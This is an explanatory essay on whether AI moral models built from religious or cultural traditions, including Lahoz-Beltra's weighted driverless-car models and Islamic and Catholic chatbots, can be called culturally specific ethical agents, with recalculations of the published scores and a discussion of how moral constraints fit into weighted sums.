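# Can a moral model trained on a religious or cultural tradition be called a culturally specific ethical agent?

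## What the claim says and how a model is given a tradition

A moral model is a computer program that takes a description of a moral choice and returns a verdict, a score or an action. Researchers have built such programs for driverless cars, robots and chatbots. Some builders want a program to follow the morality of a particular community, and they describe its ethics as Christian, Islamic, East Asian or Western. Whether that description is accurate depends partly on how people built the program and partly on philosophical questions about what it takes to belong to a tradition, to act, and to hold a moral view.

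In *Can Generative AI Co-Evolve with Human Guidance and Display Non-Utilitarian Moral Behavior?*, Lahoz-Beltra (2026) simulated driverless cars that face a dilemma and must either swerve or stay on course. He reports that the cars chose differently depending on whether their moral models had been "trained on" Western, Eastern or Latin traditions, and he calls the cars moral agents.

The simulation was not trained in the usual sense of the word. It starts from three average weights for each culture: one for lives saved, one for duty, and one for preferences about things like age and social role. Each of 500 cars then gets its own weights, drawn at random around those averages. A Western car weights lives saved at about 1.3 and an Eastern car at about 0.9 because those averages were written into the script. The idea came from the Moral Machine survey, an online study of driverless-car dilemmas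 that Awad and colleagues published in 2018, but Lahoz-Beltra describes no step that fits the weights to the survey's answers. Weights entered by hand are evidence about what the person who chose them took a tradition to be, while weights learned from the tradition would be some evidence about the tradition itself.

### Three claims in one phrase

Descriptions like this one amount to calling the program a culturally specific ethical agent, which implies three things. "Culturally specific" implies that the model's verdicts come from this tradition and that a model of another tradition would weigh things differently. "Agent" implies that the model acts and isn't merely used. "Ethical" implies that the model takes some acts to be wrong and doesn't just return the word "wrong".

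A program can be specific to a tradition without being an agent. Suppose a Jain community's website has a list of foods compiled by the community's teachers. The list marks potatoes, carrots and onions as foods to avoid, because pulling up a root kills the whole plant along with small creatures in the soil. When a visitor types "potato", the page returns "avoid". By the definition above, this is a very small moral model. It is also about as specific to a tradition as a program could be, since hardly any other community would produce that list for that reason. But nobody would call the web page an agent. It has no opinion about killing, and the program would run exactly the same way if the verdicts were replaced with prices.

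There are other combinations. A fox is plausibly an agent but has no tradition or ethics. A woman who rejects everything her parents' church taught her and works out her own morality is an agent with an ethical view that may not belong to any particular tradition.

So evidence for one claim is not yet evidence for the others. Lahoz-Beltra's evidence is a difference in output, which at best supports the claim about content. In one of his four driving dilemmas, for instance, most of the Eastern cars swerve, while most of the Western cars stay on course.

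It also matters which claim fails. If the content isn't really the tradition's, believers get someone else's teaching presented as their own. If the model isn't an agent, it can't be responsible for its output, so a person has to be. Issuing a fatwa, a ruling on a question of Islamic law, is a serious act for which the scholar is accountable to the community and to God. Ahmad (2026) argues in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* that when a chatbot produces something that reads like a fatwa, responsibility is spread thinly across developers, institutions, the people who chose the data, and the model itself. If the model holds no ethical view, its advice can still be a useful report of what a tradition teaches, but it contains no judgement for anyone to rely on.

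### Weights, behaviour and texts

Builders have three main ways of giving a model a tradition.

The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. A weight is a number that sets how much one consideration counts. A scoring model adds up the weighted considerations for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Lahoz-Beltra's Christian model gives the sanctity of life a weight of 3.0, the avoidance of intentional harm 2.5 and the stewardship of property 0.2. ChatGPT chose the principles, drawing on religious texts, scholarly works and websites. Changing the numbers and a few of the terms produces an Islamic model.

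Anyone can read a model like this, which is a merit. A theologian who thinks 2.5 is far too low for intentional harm can see the figure and object to it. But the figure has no source. The paper cites Romans 3:8 ("Do not do evil that good may come") in support of the principle, but no reading of Paul yields 2.5 rather than 2 or 40. Lahoz-Beltra more or less concedes this when he describes the step from principle to number as a "functional approximation" for computation and says that it does not faithfully represent theological reasoning.

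A model can instead learn its values from what members of a group do. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had American adults play an online cooking game in which a chef earns points by delivering onion soup. The player's onions are close to the stove, while the chef next door must walk a long way for each one. The player can help the neighbour by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this takes time, so the player earns fewer points.

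The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of the games. This technique starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward. If the players in one group keep leaving onions on the bridge even when this leaves them worse off, the inverse technique will tend to assign sharing a higher value. A program that then acts to maximise the learned reward will share onions too.

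Here the program learns the value of generosity from data, rather than having someone set it in advance, and a critic can ask who the players were and whether a soup game is a good way to study their morals. But the program learns how a group behaves on average, which may differ from what the group's teachers tell it to do. The researchers' wording has become more careful on this point. The 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, proposed that an AI should acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes", while the conclusion of the journal version refers to learning "culturally-typical behaviors and values".

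The remaining way is to use a language model together with a tradition's texts, and most current religious chatbots work like this. A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To train it, a program feeds it some text, compares its prediction with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers do this with text from across the internet, then train the model further on examples of good answers so that it behaves like a chatbot. Anyone with access to the numbers can continue the training on a smaller set of texts, such as the writings of one school of law. Engineers call this fine-tuning.

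A prompt is the text that the model receives at the moment of use, and it affects the answer without altering any of the model's numbers. It can be an instruction, such as "Answer as a Catholic moral theologian," or a page of scripture pasted in above a question. Many products automate the pasting through retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a library and adds them to the prompt. The difference between prompting and fine-tuning matters a good deal for claims about tradition, because a model that has only a Catholic prompt stops being Catholic, in whatever sense it was, once the prompt is removed, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself.

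Descriptions of actual products blur the difference between training and retrieval. Magisterium AI is a chatbot from the Catholic technology company Longbeard. Forbes Hrvatska's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* (2026) says in one sentence that it uses existing models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, and that it was trained on more than 32,000 Catholic doctrines and teachings. Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI* says it draws on a curated library, which sounds much more like retrieval than training. If so, the library is Catholic, but Google or OpenAI trained the model that reads it and writes the answers. Longbeard is also developing its own Catholic model, Ephrem, which it expects to launch in 2027.

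Ahmad's comparison of Islamic chatbots shows a similar mixture. Ansari Chat uses retrieval over the Quran and the hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), and its code is public. HadithGPT was trained on about 40,000 hadith. QuranGPT's developers disclose that it runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. IslamicGPT's developers disclose nothing, so an outsider can't tell which kind of evidence to ask for.

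Prompting can still affect a model's behavior. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites experiments by Hwang in which adding scripture to the prompt raised the scores of larger models, but not smaller ones, on a test called VirtueBench. It also changed what a model did in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A test score can't show whether the text has the effect that the tradition's own teachers would want.

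### Tradition, culture, religion and country

Lahoz-Beltra calls his Western, Eastern and Latin groups "cultures" when he sets up the simulation and "traditions" when he reports the results. A culture and a tradition are different things, and neither is the same as a religion or a country.

A tradition is a body of moral teaching, practice and argument that a community carries on over time. Argument is as much a part of it as teaching. Islamic law has several schools, and its scholars regard disagreement among them, within reasonable bounds, as a normal and often productive result of careful interpretation. Ahmad worries that chatbots hide this disagreement because their makers design them to give one fluent answer. A model could take all its rulings from respected jurists and still misrepresent the tradition if it left users thinking that the jurists agreed.

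Culture is a looser term, which Oliveira and colleagues use for the changing values, norms and behaviours that a social group shares. A culture in this sense doesn't need texts or teachers, and much of it isn't moral, such as how close to stand or when to arrive for dinner. It also doesn't correspond to a country. The researchers compared 190 people who identified as White with 110 who identified as Latino, all living in the United States.

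A religion includes worship and belief about the divine as well as morals, and one religion can contain several moral traditions. Chatbot makers recognize this. WisQu serves Shia Muslims, while most of the other chatbots Ahmad looked at follow Sunni thought. Lahoz-Beltra's Christian model merges Catholic, Orthodox, Protestant and Evangelical teaching, which he acknowledges is a simplification. He also deliberately leaves God out and uses the moral values of Christianity and Islam in secular form. The resulting Christian model might fairly summarize some Christian moral priorities, but it is not obviously a summary of the religion.

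The same person can fit two of these labels. A Catholic in Mexico City would presumably count as "Latin" in the driverless-car simulation, where that group is distinguished by the extra weight it gives to age and social role. Under the Christian model, she would have seven principles, beginning with the sanctity of life. The paper doesn't explain how to derive one profile from the other.

"East Asian" is the hardest case because the label covers several countries and more than one religion. Lahoz-Beltra assembles his East Asian model from Confucianism, Taoism, Buddhism and Shinto. For the dilemma in which he compares all three religious models directly, he describes the mixture without Shinto. The mixture is also hard to call a single tradition, since Confucians and Buddhists in China argued against one another for centuries and no single community has carried on all four bodies of teaching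 as one. Some of the sources come from outside the region. The model's principle about karma cites the Majjhima Nikaya, part of the scriptures of the Theravada Buddhism of Sri Lanka and mainland South-East Asia.

Culture gives the label some support. Classical Chinese writing and Confucian ideas about family spread through China, Korea, Japan and Vietnam, and one could reasonably speak of a shared heritage. But that is a claim about history, and someone would still have to show that people in Seoul and Shanghai share the norms in question today. Lahoz-Beltra doesn't try to. His reference for the region's religions is a 1910 book, *The Religions of Eastern Asia*, whose title refers to more than one religion.

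### What depends on the label

People outside academia also use these labels. Ahmad finds governments, companies and volunteers all building Islamic chatbots, and there is a growing Catholic movement as well. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs Longbeard, wants Catholic systems because "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," as he told Shiner (2026) in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*. He would like the Vatican to help create a benchmark for how faithful different models are to Church teaching. Sanders has a product to sell, and his company has long sponsored Crux, the outlet that ran the interview, but his proposal is sensible because it would test models' fidelity instead of just asserting it.

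Until such a test exists, users must rely mostly on the label. Ahmad thinks a denominational label can raise trust within a community but may also harden divisions between communities. Both effects seem likely, though he measures neither. For this kind of trust, it may be enough that the claim about content is true. A student who wants to know what the Catechism teaches about theft needs the right passages, whether or not the program that finds them is an agent.

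Sanders designed Magisterium AI as a research tool, but according to Forbes Hrvatska, users were bringing it personal and moral questions within three weeks of its launch. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which examines online discussions among users, found some who treated a chatbot's answers about doctrine as a sort of logical authority and others who objected that it has no spiritual authority. Unlike the student, someone who asks whether she should leave her husband needs a judgement about how the teaching applies to him, because no document mentions him. If she defers to the chatbot, she is relying on a judgement that it may not be able to make.

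Religious institutions have tended to draw the line at letting AI replace human authority. Sada El-Balad's *ما حكم الاعتماد على الذكاء الاصطناعي في تفسير النصوص الدينية؟* quotes Ahmed Abdel Azim, an official at Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's state fatwa body. He allows AI as a preliminary aid but holds that asking it is no substitute for a specialist's fatwa, because it cannot itself tell sound material from unsound. Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026) reports that an international meeting of fatwa boards in Istanbul went further in November 2026, declaring that nobody should regard AI applications as a fatwa authority. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, told Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI*, that "some decisions should never be delegated away from humans", though his example was war, not pastoral advice.

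According to Ata's *Seeking a fatwa?*, the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates tells Muslims to take rulings only from official institutions and licensed scholars, and warns them against anonymous social media accounts. But Ahmad's survey includes a chatbot from the same council, which answers common questions from a fixed, approved set of texts. This suggests that a machine may pass on an authoritative answer if an institution with authority endorses it.

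Authority to advise believers is therefore separate from all three claims in the phrase. In Islam, on Ahmad's account, it has historically rested on chains of transmission from teacher to student, juristic method and the consensus of scholars. A devout, well-read Muslim with firm moral views is an agent, has an ethical outlook and belongs to the tradition, but that doesn't qualify her to issue a fatwa. Meeting the same three conditions wouldn't qualify a chatbot either.

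## Checking a model whose traditions are sets of weights

A scoring model is the easiest kind to check for content, because anyone who has the weights can redo the sums. Lahoz-Beltra published the weights for his Christian, Islamic and East Asian models. ChatGPT chose the principles and generated the Python scripts, but it is less clear who chose the weights. Lahoz-Beltra writes that "we assigned" them and takes full responsibility for the paper, without saying how many ChatGPT proposed.

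He tested each model on three small dilemmas, then gave all three models the same "extreme" dilemma, designed to bring out their differences. In it, a vehicle can save either one child or five elderly criminals.

### How the score works

In the extreme dilemma, the Christian model scores each group with the formula below, and the vehicle saves the group with the higher total.

$$z = 3.0\,n + 2.0\,(1.2\,c + 0.9\,e) + 1.5\sqrt{n} + 1.5\,(n-u) - 0.8\,u - P$$

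Here *n* is the number of people in the group, *c* the number of children, *e* the number of elderly people and *u* the number of lawbreakers. Each life adds 3 points. Protecting the vulnerable adds 2.4 for a child and 1.8 for an elderly person (a pregnant or disabled person would add 3). "Save more lives" adds 1.5 times the square root of the group's size, so each extra person adds less than the one before. Each law-abiding person adds 1.5 for innocence, and each lawbreaker subtracts 0.8 for justice. *P* is the penalty for intentional harm. It is 5 points, twice that principle's weight of 2.5.

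The Islamic model uses the same formula with different weights and an extra term for mercy. The East Asian model has its own formula, though much of it serves the same function.

| What the weight applies to | Christian | Islamic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each life | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Vulnerable people | 2.0 | 2.5 | none |
| Children (care for the young) | none | none | 2.0 |
| Elderly people (respect for elders) | none | none | 2.5 |
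| Square root of the group's size | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Each law-abiding person | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Each lawbreaker (subtracted) | 0.8 | 2.0 | none |
| Mercy towards children and disabled people | 0.0 | 2.2 | none |
| Intentional harm (doubled, then subtracted) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Property or nature | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The East Asian model's 2.2 for a law-abiding person is the sum of 1.0 for law and order and 1.2 for moral purity. The square-root term is called "save more lives" in the Islamic model and "collective harmony" in the East Asian one, but its weight is 1.8 in both, so it adds the same number of points.

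### One child or five elderly criminals

The Christian totals work out as follows.

| Term | One child | Five elderly criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity of life | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| Protect the vulnerable | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Save more lives | 1.5 | 3.354 |
| Respect innocence | 1.5 | 0 |
| Promote justice | 0 | −4.0 |
| Avoid intentional harm | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Total | 3.4 | 18.354 |

Lahoz-Beltra reports these totals, which match his formula only if its deduction for property is left out. The Islamic model gives the child 6.3 and the criminals 16.775, and the East Asian model gives them 4.2 and 25.925. All three models therefore save the criminals by wide margins.

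He attributes this to the heavy weight each system gives to human life. That weight contributes the most, but other principles also favor the criminals. His sources for protecting the vulnerable include Jesus welcoming the children, yet that principle gives the criminals 9.0 points and the child 2.4, because there are five criminals. In the East Asian model, respect for elders gives the criminals 12.5 points, almost as many as reverence for life does.

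The penalty for intentional harm can't affect the choice, because Lahoz-Beltra subtracts it from both options' totals. He does this on purpose, since saving either group means harming the other, and penalising only one side would have favoured the child. This is a fair enough way to set up the dilemma, but the gap between the totals is 14.954 whether the penalty is 5 points or 5,000. He suggests that users who want "a stricter deontological prohibition on intentional harm" can raise this weight, but in this dilemma the vehicle would still save the criminals however high they set it. Whether the scriptures he cites permit this kind of trade-off is a separate question.

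Five against one is also a poor test of whether the models differ, because the difference in numbers outweighs every other factor. The paper doesn't calculate what would happen with fewer criminals, but its published weights make this possible. The scores below are new calculations and leave out the penalty, since it cancels.

| Group | Christian | Islamic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 8.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
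| One elderly criminal | 5.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Two elderly criminals | 10.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| Three elderly criminals | 14.6 | 14.4 | 19.0 |

In this dilemma, the choice of tradition changes the result only when there are exactly two criminals. The Islamic model then saves the child, while the Christian and East Asian models save the criminals. Every model saves the child when there is one criminal and the criminals when there are three.

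Even that difference depends on the Christian weight for mercy being 0.0, which is strange for Christianity. It also conflicts with another experiment in the same paper, where Lahoz-Beltra gives Christian mercy a weight of 2.5, higher than the Islamic 2.2, and cites the Sermon on the Mount. If the Christian model had even the Islamic weight for mercy here, the child would score 10.6 and outscore two criminals. The Christian and Islamic models would then agree however many criminals there were.

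### Verdicts that don't follow from the formulas

Some of the published results don't match the published formulas. In the first of the small dilemmas, one child against three adults, the Christian model gives the child 13.5 points and the adults 16.1. In the next, one child against one elderly person, the child gets 8.4, which matches the formula's score for one child. The formula gives 13.5 for a child together with a law-abiding adult, so the script seems to have counted an extra person in the first dilemma.

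The slip does not change the Christian verdict, which favours the three adults either way, but it may matter a great deal for the East Asian one. Lahoz-Beltra reports that the East Asian model slightly favoured the child over the three adults, and he interprets this as a Buddhist and Confucian balance between compassion and collective well-being. Of the dilemmas he gave to all three religions' models, this is the only one on which their verdicts differ. But with no penalty on either side, his East Asian formula gives a lone child 9.0 and the three adults 13.75. If an adult is standing next to the child, the pair scores 14.3, more than the three adults.

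The pair wins because of how the formula defines harmony. This earlier version of the East Asian model gives a group of two 3 points for "harmony and balance", a group of one or three 1.5 points, and larger groups less. Without that term, the three adults would win by about 12.3 to 11.3. Lahoz-Beltra cites the *Analects* and the *Tao Te Ching* for harmony, but he doesn't name a passage or explain why harmony should be greatest when exactly two people survive.

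The same formula gives an elderly person 9.25 and a child 9.0, yet he reports that the model saved the child, "in line with Confucian respect for young people". Perhaps the script differs from the printed formula, or it applied the harm penalty to only one of them. The explanation is more worrying than the mismatch, because filial piety would have explained saving the elderly person just as well. An explanation that fits either verdict is not evidence that the model has captured Confucian ethics.

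The Islamic weights also change between experiments. The sanctity of life rises from 3.2 to 3.5, protection of the vulnerable from 2.3 to 2.5 and intentional harm from 2.8 to 3.0, while respect for innocence falls from 2.0 to 1.8. Lahoz-Beltra gives no reason for these changes. The earlier formula, which has no square-root term, would favor saving the child over three elderly criminals, by 10.2 to 9.8, and would favor the criminals only once there were four. The later formula favors them at three. The two Islamic models therefore differ as much on this dilemma as the later Islamic model and the Christian one do.

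He writes that Islamic values "can produce distinctive moral judgments compared to Western models", and he counts the Christian model as Western. But the Islamic and Christian models produced the same verdict on each of the three small dilemmas he gave to both.

Lahoz-Beltra also built versions on a simulated quantum computer, which he describes as a metaphor for moral uncertainty. The simplest works like a fair coin with mercy on one side and justice on the other. The program tosses it 1,024 times and multiplies each side's share of the tosses by a weight, so the score is roughly the average of the two weights. The score is 2.15 for Christianity, whose weights are 2.5 and 1.8, and 2.10 for Islam. The East Asian weights, 2.0 for compassion and 2.3 for harmony, should also average 2.15, but he reports 2.05, which would require a fair coin to land on compassion 83% of the time. He attributes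 Christianity's slightly higher score to its emphasis on mercy.

In a second version, he sets the bias of each coin himself, to favour mercy 75% of the time for Christianity, 50% for Islam and about 85% for East Asia. The simulation returns those percentages, and from them he concludes that Islam "adopts a perfect balance between mercy and justice". A third version adds a second coin, for the individual against the collective good, and a setting for "entanglement" meant to capture East Asian interdependence, though he notes that this setting doesn't change the outcome probabilities. His formula makes mercy towards an individual the most common outcome for both Christianity and East Asia, at 64% each, but he reports 40% for Christianity and finds that East Asia leans towards the collective.

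### The Western, Eastern and Latin cars

The simulation of Western, Eastern and Latin driving is circular in the same way as the biased coins. The 500 cars of each culture face four dilemmas, each with numbers for lives, duty and preferences. A car multiplies these numbers by its own three weights and adds the results. The logistic function, a standard curve, turns the sum into a probability of swerving. A random draw then decides whether the car swerves, so even two identical cars can behave differently.

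The average weights for lives, duty and preferences are 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 for Western cars, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.5 for Eastern cars, and 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 for Latin cars. The weights of individual cars vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the first dilemma, swerving saves two lives but breaks a moral rule. Lahoz-Beltra enters this as 2 for lives, −1 for duty and 0 for preferences. For the average Western car, the weighted sum is 2 × 1.3 − 0.8 = 1.8, which the curve converts to an 86% chance of swerving. He reports that 87% of Western cars swerved.

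The rest of his results are just as easy to predict from the averages, without simulating any cars.

| If the car swerves | Western: predicted / reported | Eastern: predicted / reported | Latin: predicted / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lives saved, rule broken | 86% / 87% | 62% / 63% | 73% / 72% |
| One life lost, rule kept | 44% / 45% | 66% / 66% | 61% / 57% |
| Three lives saved, rule badly broken | 94% / 93% | 65% / 67% | 87% / 84% |
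| No lives at stake, rule kept | 63% / 61% | 74% / 73% | 63% / 62% |

Lahoz-Beltra then ran a chi-square test, which measures how often differences this large would occur by chance if all three cultures swerved at the same rate. They would occur less than 5% of the time, and he concludes that there are significant cultural differences. But he had already given the cultures different weights, so the test could only recover a difference he had put into the model. The test would be informative in a survey of real drivers, since nobody knows in advance whether those groups agree.

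White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, object to the same practice in ecology. They point out that the programmer already knows the groups differ, and that anyone running the simulation can make the result as significant as they like by running it more times. In one of their examples, researchers ran 24,000 simulations of a rocky reef to compare three versions of how lobsters hunt. The result was overwhelmingly significant, although the choice of version made little difference to the reef.

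The cars show the same effect of sample size. In the last dilemma, 61% of Western, 73% of Eastern and 62% of Latin cars swerved. With 100 cars per culture, those percentages would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant by the usual standard. With 500 cars per culture, the p-value is below 0.0001, though the differences between the cultures are the same.

White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference instead, and Troitzsch recommends the same for the social sciences in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*. That would be an improvement, but here the weights directly determine the size of the difference too. To learn anything about actual cultures, someone would have to compare the cars with people.

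The data for such a comparison exist. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports that the Moral Machine survey gathered 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The analysis sorted countries into three clusters. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* calls them Western, Eastern and Southern, so even the label "Latin" doesn't come from the survey.

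*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), by Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average, much as the weights of the simulated cars do. But it starts from people's answers in the survey and infers both the individual weights and the group's average from them. This method could produce an average the researchers didn't expect. Lahoz-Beltra cites the paper, but his averages couldn't have surprised him because he chose them himself.

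### The author's caveats

Lahoz-Beltra acknowledges much of this. He concedes that his numbers don't faithfully represent theology, and he lists the problem of justifying them as an important limitation. Religious ethics, he writes, is mainly qualitative and depends on context and interpretation, so a number for the sanctity of life has a precision that theologians don't claim. He leaves the question of whether Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox weights would differ to future work. He also concedes that his religious models maximise a utility function and don't follow rules, even though the paper has "Non-Utilitarian" in its title.

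He also had ChatGPT write a filter to choose the most ethical of several sentences, but the filter chose "It is right to insult others if they disagree". It only looked for forbidden words, and it penalized "insult" less than "harm", which appeared in a sentence about avoiding harm. He takes this as proof that such code still needs human guidance.

Given these caveats, it would be unfair to accuse him of claiming to have put Christianity into a formula. But he doesn't keep to them when he discusses his results. He repeatedly treats a verdict that follows from the weights as showing what the religion favours, which it can't do if the weights aren't a faithful picture of that religion.

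### What to ask about any scoring model

A check should start with who set the weights and whether that person had any standing or training in the tradition. The answer "ChatGPT, with human guidance" would not reassure a believer. It would also help to know whether two scholars of the tradition, working separately, would choose similar weights. If their weights differed widely, the model's weights would reflect the opinion of whichever scholar the builder asked.

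The source of the weights also needs checking. A citation such as Romans 3:8 doesn't supply a numerical weight. Survey data can, but it measures only how people answered. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the case of a culture that places less value on members of a minority. Weights inferred from that culture's answers would reproduce the prejudice in the model, even if the culture's religious teachings had always condemned it.

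The builder can also test how much the verdicts depend on the weights. One test is to swap one tradition's weights for another's. If hardly any verdicts change, the label is not very informative. Another is to move each weight within a range that the tradition's adherents would accept. If a verdict changes when a weight moves from 2.0 to 1.8, and adherents would accept either value, nobody should attribute that verdict to the tradition.

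The cases that do change are the ones to show to people who know the tradition. The weights for the extreme dilemma produce one such case. Suppose the vehicle can save either a law-abiding 40-year-old or an elderly criminal. The Christian model saves the 40-year-old by a score of 6.0 to 5.5, as does the Islamic one by 7.1 to 5.6. The East Asian model saves the criminal by 7.1 to 6.8, because it gives respect for elders more weight than law and moral purity combined. A Confucian scholar could say whether that is right, but Lahoz-Beltra doesn't report asking one.

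## Checking whether a tradition's rules survive as weights

The Christian model could misrepresent Christian ethics even if a panel of theologians approved every weight, because adding up weighted considerations is already a moral commitment. In a sum with finite weights, enough of one good makes up for any harm. Utilitarians accept this, but many religious moralists don't, at least for some acts, and one of the principles in Lahoz-Beltra's tables seems to rule it out.

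In his table of Christian principles, the one based on Romans 3:8 is "Avoid deliberately causing harm, even if outcomes could be 'better'". This is a constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would do more good. The formula replaces it with a weight of 2.5.

### How a finite weight loses

The penalty for intentional harm cancels out in the extreme dilemma, so a case where only one option involves such harm is more revealing. Lahoz-Beltra doesn't consider such a case, but anyone can apply his formulas to one.

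In a hypothetical case, a robot surgeon can kill one healthy woman and use her organs to save several dying patients. All are law-abiding adults. If the robot refrains, the Christian formula gives 6.0 points for the woman's survival. If the robot kills her, the formula gives the points for the patients' survival minus 5 for intentional harm. These scores leave out property, as Lahoz-Beltra's reported totals do. Saving two patients is worth 11.12 points, so killing the woman scores 6.12 and the robot kills her. The Islamic and East Asian weights lead to the same decision.

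A user who found this appalling could raise the weight on intentional harm, but by how much depends on the number of patients.

| Patients saved by killing one person | The Christian weight on intentional harm must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 9.93 |
| 100 | 229.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,250,747 |

No finite weight is high enough to uphold the principle in every possible row, because the principle applies "even if outcomes could be 'better'" and sets no limit on how much better. The formula also applies the penalty once per option, so the robot would lose the same 5 points for killing ten people as for killing one.

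Some people who believe in moral constraints think that catastrophic stakes can override them, and a large finite weight might be a tolerable model of that view. But the threshold for overriding a rule is then a substantive moral claim, and it ought to come from the tradition. In the Christian model the threshold is two lives, and nothing in the paper suggests that Lahoz-Beltra intended that.

### Absolute priority

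An obvious fix is to keep the rule out of the sum. The program can first compare the options by how many killings each involves, and use the total only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The robot then never kills the healthy woman, however many patients are waiting.

An infinite penalty has nearly the same effect, except that it makes one killing and ten killings equally bad, since both totals come to minus infinity.

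Both devices work well when the program knows what each option will lead to, but a driverless car doesn't. Under standard decision theory, it would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Every journey carries some small chance of killing a pedestrian, and a small chance multiplied by an infinite penalty is still infinite, so every journey would score minus infinity. Lexical priority has a similar problem. If the car compares routes first by the chance of killing someone, a difference of one in a billion will determine its choice, even if the safer route takes an hour longer and the passenger is having a heart attack.

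Driving carries a small risk of killing someone, but hardly anyone reads the commandment against killing as a ban on driving. The builder could tell the program to ignore risks below some cut-off, but the cut-off would be another number without a source. Philosophers haven't solved this problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that maximising expected value may struggle to accommodate absolute constraints. *Duty and Doubt* claims that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, have offered no systematic account of how to decide under uncertainty.

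### Intention and double effect

For the principle about intentional harm, Lahoz-Beltra's table also cites Thomas Aquinas on the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine distinguishes harm that a person intends, as a goal or as a means, from harm that she foresees as a side effect. As moralists usually state it, an act with a bad side effect can be permissible if the act isn't wrong in itself, the harm isn't the means to the good result, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. This permission doesn't cover intended harm, even for the same good result.

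The robot surgeon's case differs from that of a car that swerves away from five people and hits one. Swerving would have saved the five even if the other lane had been empty, so the death contributes nothing to the rescue, whereas the robot surgeon can carry out its plan only by using the woman's body. A formula that only counts who lives and who dies can't represent this difference, because the counts can be identical.

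Lahoz-Beltra's formulas represent intention as a switch, set to 1 or 0 for each option, that turns the penalty on or off. The program doesn't work out the setting from the facts of the case. He turns the switch on for both options in the extreme dilemma, so the deaths count as intended whichever group the vehicle saves. Double effect suggests otherwise, since a car that steers away from five people doesn't need to hit anyone to save them. The Christian model thus treats a foreseen death as an intended one, although the doctrine exists to distinguish the two.

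The Islamic model has the same gap. Lahoz-Beltra writes that its judgments emphasise intention (*niyyah*) rather than "purely outcome-based reasoning". Yet apart from the switch, its formula contains only the number of people of each kind and a deduction for property, and nothing in it represents why the vehicle acts.

Even if a car has no intentions for a formula to represent, its designers can ask whether the plan they have written depends on the victim being harmed. Weights still have a use, because somebody has to judge whether the good is important enough to justify the side effect, and the number of lives saved is surely relevant to that. But the doctrine allows this weighing only after people have considered what the act is and how the harm comes about.

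### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

A defender of scoring models can reply that this counts only against Lahoz-Beltra's formulas, not against scoring in general. In its simplest form, consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, but it doesn't specify what makes an outcome better. So a builder can perhaps find, for any rule, a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. Philosophers call this "consequentialising" a theory.

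*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a simple method from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to build whatever features of an act the theory considers relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, that consequence gets lexical priority over the rest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the method to a religious case. Suppose acts are right when they accord with God's will, and God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist version ranks an outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above one in which she breaks them, and requires her to bring about the higher-ranked outcome. Under this version, lying and murder are still wrong, and honouring one's parents is still obligatory.

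To get the verdicts right, though, the ranking has to include who does what. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so if the ranking only counts them, Abe should break his. Most people think he should keep it. Robert Nozick made the same point about rights. If violations of rights are simply bad things to minimise, it is right to kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two. The usual solution is to give Abe his own ranking, on which his breaking a promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs.

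The ranking also has to be relative to time. A strict rule against lying forbids Abe to lie today even if doing so would stop him from telling two lies tomorrow, so today's lie must rank as worse than tomorrow's two, although all three are his. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the project as letting value vary with the agent and the time. On its account, an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, a requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

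A programmer could implement all of this. The robot surgeon would need a record of which deaths it causes itself, and when, plus a rule that ranks its own killings below everything else. But this would be a scoring model only in a loose sense. Its ranking would no longer measure how good an outcome is from a shared point of view, since two robots could rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders. It would also have little in common with a list of seven or eight finite weights. The reply therefore shows that some ranking might reproduce a tradition's verdicts, but it doesn't rescue the Christian formula.

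### Limits to the rewriting

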